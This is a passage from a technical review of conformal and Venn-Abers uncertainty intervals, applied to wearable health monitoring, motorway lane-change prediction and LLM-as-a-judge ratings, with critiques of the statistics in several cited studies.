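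When the target is a number, such as blood pressure, a conformal interval has its usual meaning. The guide gives the example of a doctor who starts treatment if blood pressure exceeds a limit. If the whole interval is above the limit, the doctor can treat with confidence. If the interval contains the limit, the doctor may repeat the measurement or use a more accurate device. This is the crossing rule from earlier, with another measurement instead of a referral.

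The target for atrial fibrillation is a yes/no label. The guide describes conformal prediction as awkward for such tasks and presents Venn-Abers prediction as an alternative that gives an interval for the probability. The Venn-Abers guarantee does not ensure that this interval contains the patient's true probability.

In their guide, Harris and colleagues summarise benchmarks of several ways to estimate uncertainty. On atrial fibrillation, methods that adjust a finished model's probabilities made them reliable overall but still unreliable within each class, with estimates biased towards the more common class. On blood pressure, adjustment helped some models when the training and test data shared patients, but generally did not help on unseen patients. Harris and colleagues count conformal and Venn-Abers methods among these adjustments, and warn that data from unseen patients may violate the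 assumptions of some methods.

A wearable device has to work for its new owner, so the results on unseen patients matter most. Harris and colleagues argue that doctors also need to know how reliable each individual prediction is, and they call for better ways to measure this. As shown earlier, no method can guarantee useful intervals for every individual case without further assumptions, but developers can still check reliability for separate classes, signal qualities and groups of patients. The guide leaves rules for discarding uncertain estimates to future work.

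### Lane changes on motorways

In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) predict whether a car will stay in its lane, move left or move right within the next few seconds. Their data come from drone recordings of motorways, all filmed at 25 frames per second in sunny daytime weather. The model updates its probabilities with every frame. Venn-Abers prediction then turns the combined probability of a lane change into an interval.

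The researchers compared three calibration methods on two versions of the model, one based on a mixture of normal distributions and the other on decision trees. The table gives the average gap between the predicted probability of a lane change and its observed frequency.

| Calibration method | Mixture model | Tree model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.093 | 0.056 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.036 | 0.022 |
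| Beta calibration | 0.054 | 0.031 |
| Venn-Abers, merged value | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| *Average width of the Venn-Abers interval* | *0.033* | *0.031* |

Isotonic regression gave the best calibrated single probabilities for both models, so the case for Venn-Abers prediction depends on its intervals. Kılınç and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not strictly apply, because successive frames depend on each other. They keep the intervals anyway, arguing that wide ones indicate uncertainty and narrow ones suggest confidence.

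Even without the guarantee, the width of the interval indicates how much calibration data supports the probability. The width is roughly 1 divided by the number of cases in the group, so an average width of 0.031 suggests groups of about 32 cases. For a group of that size with a frequency of 50%, the standard error is about 0.09, nearly three times the width. If several of the 32 cases come from the same car or the same traffic jam, the real uncertainty is even larger, but the interval does not widen.

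The calibration errors support the same conclusion. For both models, the average gap between the merged probability and the observed frequency was larger than the average width of the interval. A planning system that treated the interval as a range for the true chance of a lane change would be overconfident.

The mix of cases may cause a larger error. The published precision and recall imply that staying in lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common in the test data, whereas most moments on a real road do not precede a lane change. Suppose the calibration data had the same equal mix, but only 5% of moments on the road precede a lane change. If the cases within each class are otherwise the same, a reported 50% probability of a lane change would correspond to a real probability of less than 3%, and a narrow interval around 50% would not reveal the error.

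Kılınç and colleagues did not test whether the model makes more mistakes when the interval is wide, and they propose no rule for abstaining. Developers could run a simple test by keeping all the frames from some cars out of training and calibration, then comparing the error rates for wide and narrow intervals among predictions with similar probabilities. Until someone does this, the width is an untested warning sign. Computing it takes only about 1 millisecond per frame, and a new frame arrives every 40 milliseconds.

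### Intervals around a language model's ratings

Developers often use one language model to judge the output of another, for example to rate the fluency of a summary from 1 to 5 in place of a human reader. If the interval is meant to contain the human rating, the plain interval method applies with its usual guarantee, because human ratings can be observed. The guarantee does not imply that the human ratings are correct.

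Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine interval methods with three LLM judges. For each text, they recorded the judge's log-probabilities for all five ratings, which contain more information than the chosen rating alone. They trained the interval methods on human-rated texts to relate these log-probabilities to the human ratings. They used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, repeated this with 30 random splits, and aimed for 90% coverage.

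#### Adjusting the ends to possible ratings

A continuous interval such as 2.2 to 3.9 is awkward when human ratings can only be whole numbers. Sheng and colleagues move its ends to possible ratings, and there are two ways to do this:

- **Shrinking:** the interval becomes the single rating 3. Coverage stays the same, because no possible rating lies in the parts that were cut off.
- **Expanding:** the interval becomes 2 to 4. Coverage can only rise, because the interval now also contains the ratings 2 and 4.

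The method also works for finer scales. The average of three raters' scores moves in steps of a third, so an interval from 4.6 to 4.9 can become 4.67 to 5. Any gain in coverage must come from expanding the interval, since shrinking it never adds a rating.

The table shows results for one judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with R2CCP, which Sheng and colleagues consider the best compromise between coverage and width. The maximum interval width is 4. The first four rows are for summaries, and the others are for written reasoning on four standard datasets.

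| What the judge rated | Width after adjustment | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the source | 0.68 | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| Coherence | 2.30 | 90.1% | 93.2% |
| Fluency | 0.89 | 90.1% | 91.8% |
| Relevance | 1.99 | 89.8% | 93.0% |
| CosmosQA | 2.91 | 87.0% | 90.6% |
| DROP | 2.25 | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| e-SNLI | 1.80 | 87.9% | 92.4% |
| GSM8K | 1.82 | 85.3% | 86.9% |

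The intervals for consistency and fluency are narrow enough to be useful, but those for reasoning are much less informative. Human ratings for reasoning are whole numbers, so an interval with a width of 2.91 contains almost four of the five possible ratings on average.

Sheng and colleagues attribute the low coverage on reasoning to the small datasets, which have about 200 texts each. However, a small calibration set makes coverage vary more from split to split but doesn't lower its average below 90%. The shortfall therefore suggests that the study departed from the standard method. For example, an interval model may have been trained on the same texts later used to set the width of its intervals, or its intervals may have ended just short of a possible rating. The adjustment fixes the second problem, and a plot in the paper shows many human ratings just outside the intervals.

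#### The midpoint as a better rating

Sheng and colleagues also used the midpoint of each interval as a corrected rating. For fluency, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the average error fell from 1.98 points to 0.49, and the mean squared error fell by 88.7%. For coherence, the average error fell from 1.06 to 0.72. The correction changed the ranking of texts much less. The rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.22 to 0.33 for fluency and from 0.45 to 0.51 for coherence.

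Most of the improvement probably comes from removing the judge's bias. Unlike the judge's original rating, the midpoint uses hundreds of human ratings from the calibration set. A simple regression fitted to the same ratings might do equally well, but the study does not include one. Showing the judge its interval and asking it to reconsider was less successful, because the judge often did not move to the next whole number.

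#### Does a larger set mean a less reliable rating?

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, propose using the size of the prediction set to measure how far to trust each rating. They tested four judges on four criteria, using 240 summaries from the same collection. Across 1,918 ratings, set size had a rank correlation of 0.576 with the difference between the judge's rating and the human one.

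This correlation says little about individual summaries. The method uses the plain interval f(x) ± q, limited to the ratings from 1 to 5. For a given judge, criterion and calibration set, q is the same for every summary, so the size of the set depends only on the judge's rating:

| Judge's rating | Set with q = 1 | Set with q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| 3 | 2–4 | 1–5 |
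| 4 | 3–5 | 2–5 |
| 5 | 4–5 | 3–5 |

The correlation of 0.576 combines all 16 judge-criterion pairs. A pair with large errors gets a large q and therefore large sets, so pooling the pairs itself creates a correlation. Within single criteria, the correlation was 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance.

Gupta and Kumar also found that different judges tend to give large sets to the same summaries, and concluded that set size measures how hard a summary is to rate. But two judges that give a summary similar ratings will tend to produce sets of similar relative size, whether or not it is hard to rate.

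They suggest accepting a rating if its set holds at most two labels and considering a human rating if the set holds all five. With q = 1, this rule accepts only ratings of 1 and 5. With q = 2, it accepts no ratings and refers every 3 to a human. For a given q, the rule therefore applies fixed cutoffs to the judge's rating.

The study also appears to contradict Sheng and colleagues about fluency. Gupta and Kumar's sets for fluency contained between 4.8 and 5 of the five ratings on average, and the two researchers advise against trusting any judge on this criterion. Sheng and colleagues used R2CCP and obtained fluency intervals less than one point wide, even though two of the judges were the same in both studies. Bias probably explains the difference, since GPT-4o mini's fluency ratings differed from human ratings by almost two points on average in the earlier study. An interval centred on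 such a rating must be very wide, but a method that first learns to correct the bias can give a narrow one. Large sets can therefore mean that a judge needs recalibration, even when its ratings contain useful information.

#### Judges of images

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, applied the method of Sheng and colleagues to judges that rate answers about images. On a benchmark with 14 kinds of task and one human rating per answer, one judge's intervals had an average width of 3.05 out of a possible 4. On a captioning benchmark with several raters per caption, the same judge's intervals averaged 0.68. Coverage was 90% on both benchmarks.

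The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the tasks and the quality of the human ratings. Their comparison changes both at once, so it cannot separate their effects. The choice of judge also matters. On the captioning benchmark, this judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.906 with human ratings, compared with only 0.128 for another, larger judge.

On the first benchmark, adjusting the interval ends to whole numbers raised coverage from 90% to 98%, but it also raised the average width to 3.60 on a scale from 1 to 5. More than two thirds of the adjusted intervals covered over 75% of the scale. With whole-number ends, intervals that wide must run from 1 to 5, so they rule out no scores. Coverage was lowest for the worst answers, at 88.9%, because the judges systematically rated them too highly.

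A judge with wide intervals can still be useful. Of the 14 tasks, the first judge's ratings correlated most strongly with human ratings on questions about charts (0.507), but its intervals there were 3.08 wide. Kumar and colleagues conclude that developers can use such a judge to compare answers, but should not rely on its exact ratings.

The results also show that a judge's own confidence can be an unreliable threshold for accepting its ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its chosen rating a probability above 99% in 83% of cases, but it matched the human rating in only 32% of all cases. Even if every match had been among the confident ratings, only about 39% of those ratings would have been right, so a rule that accepts ratings above 99% confidence would accept mostly wrong ones. Conformal intervals based on the same probabilities had close to 90% coverage, but their average width was 2.85.

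### From past data to practice

Most of these results come from recorded data: hospital records, drone videos and published collections of human ratings. The mammography study compared the system with radiologists reading the same kind of images, but the image set contained far more cancers than ordinary screening finds. None of the studies followed a system in routine use or measured how much harm abstention prevented.

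These studies also don't show whether intervals are better than simpler ways to abstain, because none of them made a fair comparison. That would mean referring the same share of cases with each method, one based on the interval and the other on a calibrated score, and then counting the errors in the remaining cases.

Measuring harm would require larger studies. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether abstention reduces serious dosing errors from 2% of patients to 1%. A randomised trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The trial would also have to count the harm that abstention causes, such as delayed treatment, unnecessary tests and mistakes by the doctors who take over referred cases.
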